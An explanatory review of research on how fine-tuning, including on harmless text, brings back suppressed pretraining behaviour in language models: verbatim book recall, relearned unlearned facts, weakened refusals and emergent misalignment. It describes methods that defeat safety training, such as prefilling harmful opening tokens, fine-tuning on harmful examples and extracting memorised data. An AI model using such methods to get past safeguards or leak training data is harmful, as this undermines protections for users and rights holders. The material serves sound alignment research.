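# How the style of fine-tuning data affects which pretraining behaviours return in language models

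## Background: suppressed behaviour, fine-tuning and the meanings of closeness

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller collection of texts, usually to suit it to a particular job such as answering customers or drafting fiction. It sometimes brings back material that the model learned in its initial training, called pretraining, and that its developers later trained it to suppress. This material may be passages from novels or a hostile way of talking, and it can return even though the new texts do not contain it. Some researchers think that more of it returns when the style of the new texts is closer to that of the pretraining texts.

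Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned the same models on either a novelist's prose or short machine-written stories, then asked for scenes from another author's novel. The models trained on the novelist's prose reproduced long stretches of the other author's novel word for word, while those trained on the machine-written stories reproduced hardly any. The two training sets differ in many ways, so it is not obvious which difference explains the result.

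### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting them. The model receives a vast body of mostly human-written text, cut into words and parts of words called tokens, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that really follows is x_t, the training loss at that position is

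−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is small when the model gave the right token a high probability. After each batch of text the training procedure nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The result is a base model. It will continue a recipe, an insult or a page of a novel, because the pretraining text held all of these.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards some of the model's own attempts over others) and alignment procedures. An aligned model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and avoids reciting protected text. Training often continues after release, especially for models whose weights anyone can download.

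None of these later stages has to delete anything. Making the opening words of a page improbable is enough to stop a model from reciting it, and He and colleagues build on earlier work which found that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-3.1-405B shows how much can remain, since its developer published both the base and the aligned weights. Liu and colleagues measured book memorization coverage (bmc@5), the share of a book's words that fall inside some verbatim run of at least five words produced by the model. The base model reached 92 percent, while the aligned model scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent on the tested books.

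In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap more closely in small models. They trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the dropped rules, but their internal representations of those rules began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar lag.

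### Suppressed or erased, reactivated or learned afresh

Content is suppressed if the weights still encode it but the model no longer produces it in ordinary use, and erased if the weights no longer encode it. Usage varies between papers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed only if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. By that rule, unlearning (training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model) counts as erasure, even though light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, instead uses a scale that runs from suppressed behaviour through weakened representations to removal. The definition based on weights is the useful one for studying what fine-tuning brings back, and it classes much unlearned knowledge as suppressed.

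Questioning a model cannot establish whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs matched almost perfectly on both English and Korean text. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's slow pace, which suggests that the bilingual model's weights still held traces of Korean that its outputs had not revealed.

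Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, examined which tests can detect such a difference, using cases where the answer was known in advance. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, then built comparison models for 48 of those people. Some never saw the 48. Others unlearned them while their lower layers stayed frozen, so the facts were still inside by construction. On a scale where 0.5 means that a test cannot tell the two kinds of model apart and 1 means that it separates them perfectly, tests of the models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Internal and relearning tests scored between 0.65 and 1.00. One of these was a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the city from the model's internal activations. Another was relearning gain, which measures how much fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people improves the model's results on the other half, compared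 with fine-tuning on people it had never seen in training.

These tests can contradict each other. Kaleem applied them to two standard unlearning methods on the larger model and scored the results on a scale from 0 (never taught) to 1 (taught and never unlearned). At one layer, about three quarters of the way through the network, the unlearned models scored between 0.00 and 0.11 on probes, which looks like erasure, but between 0.70 and 3.2 on relearning gain, which does not. Relearning is the more relevant test if the concern is later fine-tuning, but the evidence is limited because the models were tiny, each fact was a single word, and the fact-by-fact separation for one of the two methods was only 0.58 to 0.61.

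Kaleem also found a sign of unlearning that is easier to measure. A model that never learned where someone was born would not be expected to rank the true city below the others, but the unlearned models gave it a far lower probability than the never-taught models did. Part of the drop was general damage, since it also appeared for people who were in no model's training data.

Reactivation is the return of suppressed content or behaviour after fine-tuning on data that does not contain it, whereas in new learning the model acquires something from the fine-tuning data itself. To tell them apart, researchers must check that the target is absent from the new data and that a control model that never learned the target does not produce it after the same fine-tuning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) set out the problem this way in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, with a model retrained from scratch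 without the forgotten data as the ideal control. "Benign relearning" means the return of unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless data that lacks it.

The control matters because a model can correctly guess facts it was never trained on. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on everything except the target facts still correctly answered a considerable share of the questions about them, probably because the remaining examples resembled the missing ones. Recovery therefore counts as reactivation only when it exceeds the accuracy of such a model.

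No such control exists for large commercial models, since nobody outside the companies can retrain a model such as GPT-4o without a given novel. This hardly matters for verbatim text, because a model does not produce several hundred words identical to a published book by chance. It does matter a great deal for habits. If a model turns hostile after fine-tuning, it may be returning to an old pattern from pretraining that alignment had covered over, or it may have generalised from the new examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) suggest only that the result may in some cases resemble patterns inherited from pretraining.

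Fine-tuning does not always bring suppressed behaviour back. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on different mixes of text went through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, and their level of misalignment generally stayed the same.

### What "style" lumps together

"Style" covers at least five properties of a training text. The first is authorship, meaning whether a human or a machine wrote it. The second is register, the level and manner of the language, which differs between a literary novel and a children's story. The third is sentence pattern. In templated text, many examples share one fixed form, such as "The full name of the author is …". The fourth is length, and the fifth is format, since the same facts can appear in a running document or in questions and answers.

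The machine-written stories in the contrast above come from a collection described in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o-mini wrote them in simple language. They average about 225 words and read at roughly a US third-grade level. The phrase "took a deep breath" appears in about 7 percent of them. Finke and colleagues worked to make the stories varied, and they are much less formulaic than an earlier collection in which 59 percent of the stories contain "once upon a time". They still differ from a novel in authorship, register and sentence pattern all at once.

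Liu and colleagues kept only stories of 300 to 500 words, used as many examples as in their main novelist condition, and put them in the same instruction format under an invented author's name, so length and format cannot easily explain the contrast. The other three properties could explain it, and so could exposure during pretraining, since the novelist's books were very probably in the pretraining text and the stories were not.

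Other datasets have human authorship without anything like a novel's form. Zhang and colleagues, for example, collected chemistry answers that people had posted on a public question-and-answer site. Comparing those answers with machine-written ones would test the effect of authorship, whereas a novel would differ from them in nearly every other way.

### Close to what?

Closeness is a relation, and studies differ in what stands at the other end. There are four main candidates.

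In the claim about novels, closeness means similarity to the pretraining text. A close dataset resembles the human-written documents the model first learned from, or even repeats some of them.

The suppressed material is a much narrower point of comparison. Yoon and colleagues compare new training sentences with the exact sentences that a model has unlearned, and their examples show that a new sentence can resemble an unlearned one in topic or in form. If the unlearned sentence is about Ainsley Veyra's employer, a sentence about Veyra's apartment has the same topic, while a sentence that uses the same template to describe a stranger's employer has the same form.

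Closeness to the alignment data means resemblance to the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that harmless datasets whose internal representations resembled those of the alignment data left models more open to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). One might instead expect such resemblance to protect a model.

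The last reference is the model's own current output. The usual measure of closeness to it is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compared reasoning examples generated by the model with examples from GPT-4o. The model's own examples had lower perplexity, and training on them caused less forgetting. A base model's output resembles its pretraining text, so the two references are nearly the same for a base model, but alignment makes them differ.

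A dataset can be close to one reference and far from another, as an invented case shows. A maritime museum wants to fine-tune an assistant whose developer has made it unlearn the home addresses of private citizens. These addresses appeared in the training data as lines of the form "The home address of N is …". The museum first uses the letters of a Victorian lighthouse keeper, which have been widely copied online. They are close to the pretraining text but far from the address lines, the refusals in the alignment data and the assistant's own tidy, modern replies. The museum then switches to two thousand lines written by the assistant, such as "The home port of the Alma is Whitby". These are far from ordinary human prose but close to the assistant's own outputs, and they share the sentence form of the unlearned address lines, though not their topic. Someone who predicted trouble from "closeness"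 could mean either dataset.

The comparison between the novelist and the stories has the same ambiguity. A novelist's prose is closer than a machine-written children's story both to pretraining text and to the suppressed novels, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of closeness.

### What returns, and in which models

Researchers have looked for four outcomes. Verbatim recall is word-for-word reproduction of pretraining text, such as pages of a book. The return of unlearned facts means that a model again gives answers that unlearning had removed from its replies. Loss of refusals means that an aligned model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.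 In an example from He and colleagues, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code answers "Hey, I feel bored" by suggesting expired medications.

Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, Zhang and colleagues with Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, and He and colleagues with Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the unlearning work used even older models, such as Llama-2-7b. All of these trail the leading models of late 2026, so the size of any effect may well differ in current systems.

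## Theories of why suppressed behaviour returns, and tests in small models

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why suppressed behaviour returns, and these explanations differ on whether the style of the fine-tuning data should matter. If alignment is a small change to a model that learned far more in pretraining, almost any further training should gradually undo it. If alignment mainly taught the model which of its many learned voices to use, suppressed behaviour should return only when the new data favours a different voice. If alignment mainly changed the first few words of a reply, the openings of the answers in the new data should matter most.

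### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a link between prediction and data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits, because a standard coding method uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. The sum over a text is the training loss in different units. One can therefore treat a trained model as a compressed copy of its training data and ask which parts it compresses best. Its capacity is limited, and there is far more pretraining text than alignment data, so shortening every pretraining document slightly reduces the total more than shortening the alignment data a lot.

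Ji and colleagues then imagine a model trained on three datasets together: a large one for pretraining (D₁), a small one for alignment (D₂) and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). They derive that as D₃ grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂.

They restate this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

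D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all outcomes x.

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P puts weight on outcomes that Q makes rare. If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The relation that Ji and colleagues call elasticity is

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(P_model ‖ P_Dᵢ),

where F is the pull, |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset and the last factor is the change in the model's divergence from that dataset. The comparison is with two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times as large as the alignment set, a disturbance that shifts the model by 0.00001 relative to the pretraining text shifts it by 1 relative to the alignment data.

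In this argument, only the amount of new text matters. The proof assumes that the new text's distribution is independent of the other two and has the same general shape, so it does not account for style. Elasticity therefore predicts some reversion under almost any fine-tuning, and the same degree of it from machine-written stories as from an equal amount of a novelist's prose. On its own, it cannot explain why Liu and colleagues got long recitations with one kind of text and hardly any with the other.

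The derivation assumes joint training on all three datasets, but real fine-tuning comes last and usually includes none of the earlier data, so its loss doesn't depend on how well the model fits the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues also define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the relative length of the compressed text, and derive that it rises as D₃ grows. They interpret this rise as a loss of performance, although by their definition it means better compression.

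Their experiments do not depend on the theorem. In one, they fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each part. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the lower loss may only mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

In the other experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models given more examples in the first stage lost the behaviour it taught faster at the start of the second stage, and then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is consistent with a pull towards the pretrained state, but unsafe answers train directly against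 alignment, so the experiment cannot show what effect neutral text would have.

### Inferring the task or the speaker

Pretraining text comes from novelists, programmers, advertisers and people quarrelling on forums, and a model has to infer from the context which kind of text it is continuing. One can write its behaviour as a mixture,

p(x) = Σ w_m · p(x | m),

where each m is a mode, meaning a task or a kind of speaker, and w_m is the weight that the model gives it. On this account alignment raises the weight of a helpful assistant and leaves the other modes mostly intact. Later fine-tuning can shift the weights again without teaching the model anything new.

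In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed an early version of this idea, that fine-tuning biases how a model infers which task a prompt poses. To test this, they made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating them into another language, and recovered some abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to remove. Because they changed only the prompts, their result supports the idea that the abilities were still in the model, but it does not show which training text would bring them back.

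An invented example with two modes shows how style comes in. Suppose that an aligned model, asked for a scene, gives a "novelist" mode a weight of 0.01 and an "assistant" mode 0.99. The novelist mode recites a memorised page 40 percent of the time and the assistant mode never does, so the overall chance of recitation is 0.4 percent. In a mixture like this, a small training step on a text x changes the log-odds of the novelist mode in proportion to

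P(novelist | x) − w_novelist,

the probability that the text came from the novelist mode minus that mode's current weight.

A page by another novelist might be 20 times as probable under the novelist mode as under the assistant mode. The probability that it came from the novelist mode is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.99), or about 0.168, and the push is +0.158. A machine-written story might be four times as probable under the assistant mode, which gives a push of about −0.007. If enough pages by other novelists raise the novelist mode's weight to 0.6, the chance of recitation rises to 24 percent, even though none of those pages contains text from the recited book.

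On this account, style matters a great deal, but only to the extent that it distinguishes the modes. Text that is equally probable under both modes does not change their weights. Human authorship does not determine which mode a text favours either. A chemistry answer that someone posted online may favour the assistant mode, while a villain's monologue written by a machine may favour a hostile one. This account fits the contrast between the novelist's prose and the stories much better than elasticity does. However, nobody has a list of the modes in a large model. Unless researchers can locate the modes independently, as work on persona features tries to do, one can explain almost any result by supposing a suitable mode after the fact.

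### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that alignment changes the start of a reply far more than the rest. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and, at each token of an answer, measured the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. This is enough to stop most harmful answers, because

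P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest | first token),

and training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor.

The first words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful, even in a model without alignment. When Qi and colleagues made the base model Llama-2-7B start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The aligned version almost never complied with harmful requests when it began its own reply, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases.

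Fine-tuning can quickly undo such a change. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the losses and gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the answers, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. They also fine-tuned on three ordinary tasks: summarising dialogues (Samsum), writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8k). They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the aligned model.

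| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary training | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the penalty | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | n/a | 1.8% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

*Attack success rates reported by Qi and colleagues.*

The penalty removed most of the damage in Llama, which supports the idea that the damage came through the opening tokens. Gemma hardly changed under the same ordinary training, so training on answers that open without a refusal is not enough to undo alignment in every model.

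On this account, training on answers that don't begin like a refusal should weaken refusals, no matter who wrote the answers, and the style after the opening should matter little. A novelist's scene and a machine-written story should therefore have about the same effect, because neither begins with a refusal.

The shallow alignment account also fits book recall poorly because there was no initial refusal for fine-tuning to remove. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given a plot summary before any fine-tuning, did not refuse and wrote a scene that followed the plot in its own words. Shallow alignment explains lost refusals well, but it would need a further assumption to explain recitation, perhaps that the first few words of a scene determine whether the model recites a memorised page.

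### Recovery in networks small enough to read

Nobody can read from a large model's weights whether they still encode a piece of knowledge. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks, where this is possible. Each network learned to tell whether a list of true-or-false inputs satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The clauses are visible as patterns in the first layer's weights, and each clause stands for a concept that a developer might want to erase.

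The researchers erased clauses in three ways. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to recognise the clause more strongly, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. In distillation, a network with random weights learns to imitate the original only on the other clauses. They tuned each method so that the network no longer recognised the erased clause but still recognised the rest. They then fine-tuned the networks for 60 steps on only the remaining clauses and counted a clause as recovered once the network again detected 80 percent of its examples.

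| Erasure method | Not recovered, no shared inputs | Median steps | Not recovered, shared inputs | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 54% | 37 | 17% | 25 |
| Task vector | 17% | 14 | 0% | 6 |
| Distillation | 100% | none recovered | 94% | 59 |

*Recovery of an erased clause after training on other clauses, from Kodama and colleagues. Medians cover the networks that recovered.*

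Erased clauses often returned after training on new data that did not contain them, but this depended heavily on the erasure method. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had barely changed the weights, whereas the distilled networks had formed a different encoding, so little of the original remained to be recovered. Lee and colleagues' distilled language model was similar.

Recovery was faster and more reliable when the remaining clauses shared inputs with the erased one. Shared inputs are one kind of similarity to the suppressed material, and the closest thing in these networks to an effect of style.

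Kodama and colleagues next asked whether the weights had drifted at random into a state where the clause worked again, or had reversed the change made during erasure. They calculated how much of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the same line as their movement during erasure. After task-vector erasure, the share was between 0.96 and 1.00 for training on unrelated clauses. For gradient ascent, the range was wider, from 0.77 to 0.99. Random movement would give an average of only about 0.3 to 0.4, since each comparison involved between four and eight weights. The measure ignores the sign of the movement, so a high share could also mean that the weights moved further from the original, but the return of the clause makes a reversal the natural interpretation.

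This resembles the spring-like behaviour that Ji and colleagues describe. However, the "unrelated" data came from the same formula as the original training data, with only the erased clause left out. The equivalent for a language model would be training again on part of its pretraining text. The experiment did not test unfamiliar data, so its results don't establish whether any further training would bring the erased behaviour back or whether its return depends on how similar the new data is to the original.

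### How long the way back stays open

In the artificial-grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, the early suppression of the dropped rules and the much later fading of their internal representations had different causes. With the training method used, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. Steady pushes in one direction move a weight by about ηt after t steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. Covering a given distance therefore takes time proportional to 1/η with steady pushes and 1/η² with random ones. Across three learning rates, the time to suppression followed the pattern for steady pushes, and the time for the representations to fade followed the pattern for random pushes.

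Luo and colleagues found further support for this by changing the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already improbable enough. The use of dropped rules then settled at a low level instead of falling further, but the representations faded on the same schedule as before. Accumulated noise, rather than continued suppression, seems to wear the old knowledge away.

To find out how long the knowledge stays useful, they copied a model at many points during fine-tuning and retrained each copy on the full grammar. They counted the steps until 45 percent of the model's choices at a given level used dropped rules. In the full grammar, the share is 50 percent. The grammar has four levels, from pairs of neighbouring tokens up to the structure of the whole sequence. Copies taken between the early suppression and the late fading relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network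 learned them, with the largest advantage at the top. The last copy relearned only the top level faster. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because a new network learns it almost at once, while a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression.

These relearning times come from a single run. A bilingual model of about 34 million parameters behaved similarly. After English-only fine-tuning, it recovered French immediately if retraining began before its representations of French had faded, and much more slowly if retraining began later. In both cases the retraining data contained the suppressed material, so the experiments show how long fast relearning remains possible, but not whether training on unrelated text can also bring the behaviour back.

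They also gave the fine-tuned grammar model the first half of a sequence, written partly with dropped rules, and let it complete the rest. It continued almost entirely with the rules it had kept. This isn't evidence against the inference of modes, because the choice of rule at each point in this grammar is random, so a dropped rule early in a sequence doesn't help predict what follows. The pretraining data contained no consistent speakers for the model to infer, unlike a novel, where the style of one page is a good guide to the style of the next.

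### Rebound and the narrowness of alignment data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, combine a pull that does not depend on the new text with one that does. Their simplest case is a model that produces a single token, under the assumption that training on one token directly affects only that token's score. Let a be the probability that the token is an aligned one. Let q⁺ be the model's distribution over tokens when its output is aligned, q⁻ its distribution when it is not, and p the distribution of tokens in the new training data. One small step with learning rate η changes a by approximately

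η · a(1 − a) · [ (q⁺ − q⁻)·p − a Σ(q⁺ᵢ)² + (1 − a) Σ(q⁻ᵢ)² ].

The first term in the square brackets is the driving force. It is positive if the new data resemble the model's aligned outputs more than its unaligned ones, and negative if the reverse is true. The other two terms form the rebound force, which does not involve the new data. Each sum of squares measures narrowness, and is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

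Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.95, that unaligned outputs are spread evenly over 100 tokens, and that the new data resemble both kinds of output equally, so the driving force is zero. If every refusal begins with the same token, the bracket is about −0.95. If refusals have ten equally likely opening tokens, it is about −0.09, so the model with only one opening loses its alignment about ten times as fast on the same neutral data.

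Style therefore affects the outcome through both the new text's resemblance to the model's own aligned and unaligned outputs and the variety of the earlier alignment data. The second prediction, which is absent from the other accounts, suggests that alignment is easier to undo when its training data are templated, whatever text comes next.

To test this, Huang and colleagues aligned base models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in deliberately varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. Compared at equal levels of safety, models aligned on the less varied sets lost their safety faster with both kinds of fine-tuning data.

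Of these studies, the Alpaca result comes closest to testing reversion under neutral text, but Alpaca was not entirely neutral. Huang and colleagues had used it to teach the base models to follow instructions before aligning them, so the last stage took the models back to familiar data. In another experiment, they found that such a return speeds up learning. They trained models on one kind of answer, reversed the effect with the opposite kind, and then trained them on the first kind again. Models with more of the original training adapted faster the second time, even though the researchers had chosen starting points with similar scores. Alpaca's replies also mostly comply with requests, and Qi and colleagues' argument implies that the opening words of such replies could be enough to weaken refusals.

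Huang and colleagues could not measure either force directly in models with billions of parameters, and they present their results only as consistent with the theory. They did observe a clear rebound. Models that had learned to answer safely quickly returned to their earlier behaviour when trained on unsafe answers, and models that had learned harmful habits lost them within a few steps of training on benign answers.

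It is less clear whether longer alignment training protects a model. Ji and colleagues found that alignment initially fell faster after training on more alignment data. Huang and colleagues saw the suppressed behaviour return quickly however long the first stage of training had lasted, while Luo and colleagues needed more retraining steps to bring it back the longer it had been suppressed. Differences in what the studies measured may explain much of this disagreement, since a score that starts higher can fall faster and still take longer to reach a fixed level. Luo and colleagues also followed fine-tuning for up to ten million steps, far longer than the other two studies did.

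### What replaying pretraining text does

If fine-tuning on text close to the pretraining text brings old material back, mixing in actual pretraining text, a practice known as replay, should do so especially well. Liu and colleagues support their explanation of book recall by citing Kotha and Liang (2026), *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, and write that replay "reactivates knowledge from pretraining even on unrelated tasks". However, that study did not measure whether replay reactivates pretraining knowledge.

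Kotha and Liang trained models of 150 million parameters on general web text, then on 4 million tokens from a target domain (mathematics, computer code or instruction following). In some runs they used replay, which means mixing fresh web text into the second stage, and kept the total amount of training the same. They measured each model's loss on unseen text from the target domain and expressed the improvement as data efficiency, or how many times as much target data ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to reach the same loss. The best mixtures gave 1.87 times the efficiency for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. In models of 8 billion parameters, replay also raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percent on a web-navigation task and up to 2 percent on questions in Basque.

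These are gains in learning new material. The small models had not undergone alignment or unlearning, so they had no suppressed content to recover. Kotha and Liang also did not test whether any model recited its pretraining text.

Kotha and Liang found that replay helped most when the first stage had contained no target data, and in the experiment with code it stopped helping once three quarters of the target data had moved into that stage. This counts against reactivation as the explanation, because if replay reactivated stored knowledge of the target domain, it should help most when the model has already seen a lot of that domain. They suggest instead that web text stabilises the first steps of fine-tuning and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. Replay might still bring back suppressed passages in an aligned model, but testing this would require running it on a model known to contain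 them and checking whether they return.

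## Before-and-after studies: recall and prose style following fine-tuning on ordinary text

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, fine-tuned aligned chat models on 1,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, so that the models went back to continuing a text instead of holding a conversation. They then measured how much of each model's output was memorised, counting a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of web text but not in the fine-tuning data. In a second version, they fine-tuned on 1,000 passages that they had already extracted from GPT-3.5 by other means.

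| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ordinary documents | After training on memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

*Memorised share of each model's output, from Nasr and colleagues.*

The Llama result is much weaker than the others, and it is the only one with a true base model for comparison. Memorised text made up 4.11 percent of the base model's output, and even the more effective training set restored only about a third of that. For GPT-3.5, the nearest substitute is a related model that was trained to follow instructions but not for conversation, and 2.48 percent of its output was memorised. Both fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 exceeded that figure, so fine-tuning may have done more than remove alignment. Training on memorised passages may itself teach a model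 to recite memorised text.

Both training sets consisted of text already on the web, so human versus machine authorship is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The obvious difference is that GPT-3.5 had memorised one set, but memorised passages are probably unusual in other ways too. The longest was a website's terms of service, and a model that learns to write boilerplate will match other web pages more often than one that learns to write ordinary articles.

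Nasr and colleagues also prompted fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 with the openings of particular documents. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75 percent of a further set of memorised passages. They did so for about 4 percent of excerpts from published books, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data.

The researchers think this happened because fine-tuning returned the models to their pretraining objective. That fits the idea that alignment leaves a model's other modes intact. However, the training changed both the task and the text, so the models may have responded to the documents' style or simply to practice at continuing text.

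### Books and their popularity

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) prompted the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 70B with 500 tokens from a book and compared each model's next 30 tokens with the real continuation. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two passages share divided by the number that occur in either. A score of 1 means the passages use exactly the same distinct tokens. The measure ignores word order, so a middling score does not prove verbatim recall.

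They first tested nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The base model's median score was above 0.4 for five of them, including a perfect score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and below 0.2 for the other four. The aligned model scored close to noise on all nine. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 500 or 1,000 excerpts from 43 other Gutenberg books. Its scores rose clearly for the same five books, to about 0.9 for *Alice*, but did not improve for the other four. Project Gutenberg added two of those four after the model's training cutoff, and the other two are so obscure that the model may never have seen them.

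The same fine-tuning barely changed the base model's scores. If the excerpts had taught the models to guess how old books continue, the base model's scores and the scores for the late additions should also have improved. It is much more likely that the aligned model regained access to text it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers then tested recall of 32 books in the aligned model fine-tuned on 1,000 excerpts. Scores correlated at 0.5 with a book's number of ratings on Goodreads. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. Popular books probably have more copies online, so their text probably appeared more often in the model's training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also reports that models memorise very popular books the most. With the same model and the same training excerpts, recall ranged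 from almost none to almost complete, depending on the book. The style of the fine-tuning data can only affect recall of what the model stored during pretraining.

Ma and colleagues also looked at where the model had changed. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. About 14 percent of the weights changed by more than 1 percent of their original value, and about 0.15 percent changed by more than 100 percent. These large changes were concentrated in the early layers, where they were about seven times as common in the attention weights, which move information between tokens, as in the other weights.

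The researchers conclude that sparse, local changes are enough to undo the suppression, which agrees with the view of alignment as a small change to a much larger body of learning. But they measured relative change, and a weight that starts near zero can double without much effect on the model's output, so a large relative change need not be an important one. They did not test whether the large changes alone would restore recall. Their training examples also explicitly told the model to recall text from its training data, which an ordinary request for a scene would not do.

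### Personal information

Evidence suggests that the email addresses in new training text affect whether a model produces addresses it saw earlier. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of one company's email, into Wikipedia articles, using each address only once. They fine-tuned models on this text, saved a copy after every tenth of the training, and checked which addresses each copy would produce. The models did not produce some addresses soon after training on them, but did so later, while training on other people's addresses. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses.

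To find the trigger, the researchers took four of the addresses that had surfaced late and reran the later training seven times for each, using fresh text from the same dataset. On average, the address surfaced in only about 36 percent of the runs. In another experiment, they deleted all the later text that contained the names found in the addresses. Of 177 addresses that had surfaced late, only 10 still did. The trigger therefore seems to be later text that shares word pieces with an address, so a message to one Marta can help bring out the address of another. This overlap has little to do with prose style.

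However, this experiment involved no suppression in the sense used here, because the models learned the addresses during the same fine-tuning run and no later training taught them to withhold anything. The closest parallel to reactivation is that some addresses surfaced, disappeared and resurfaced when later text shared fragments with them.

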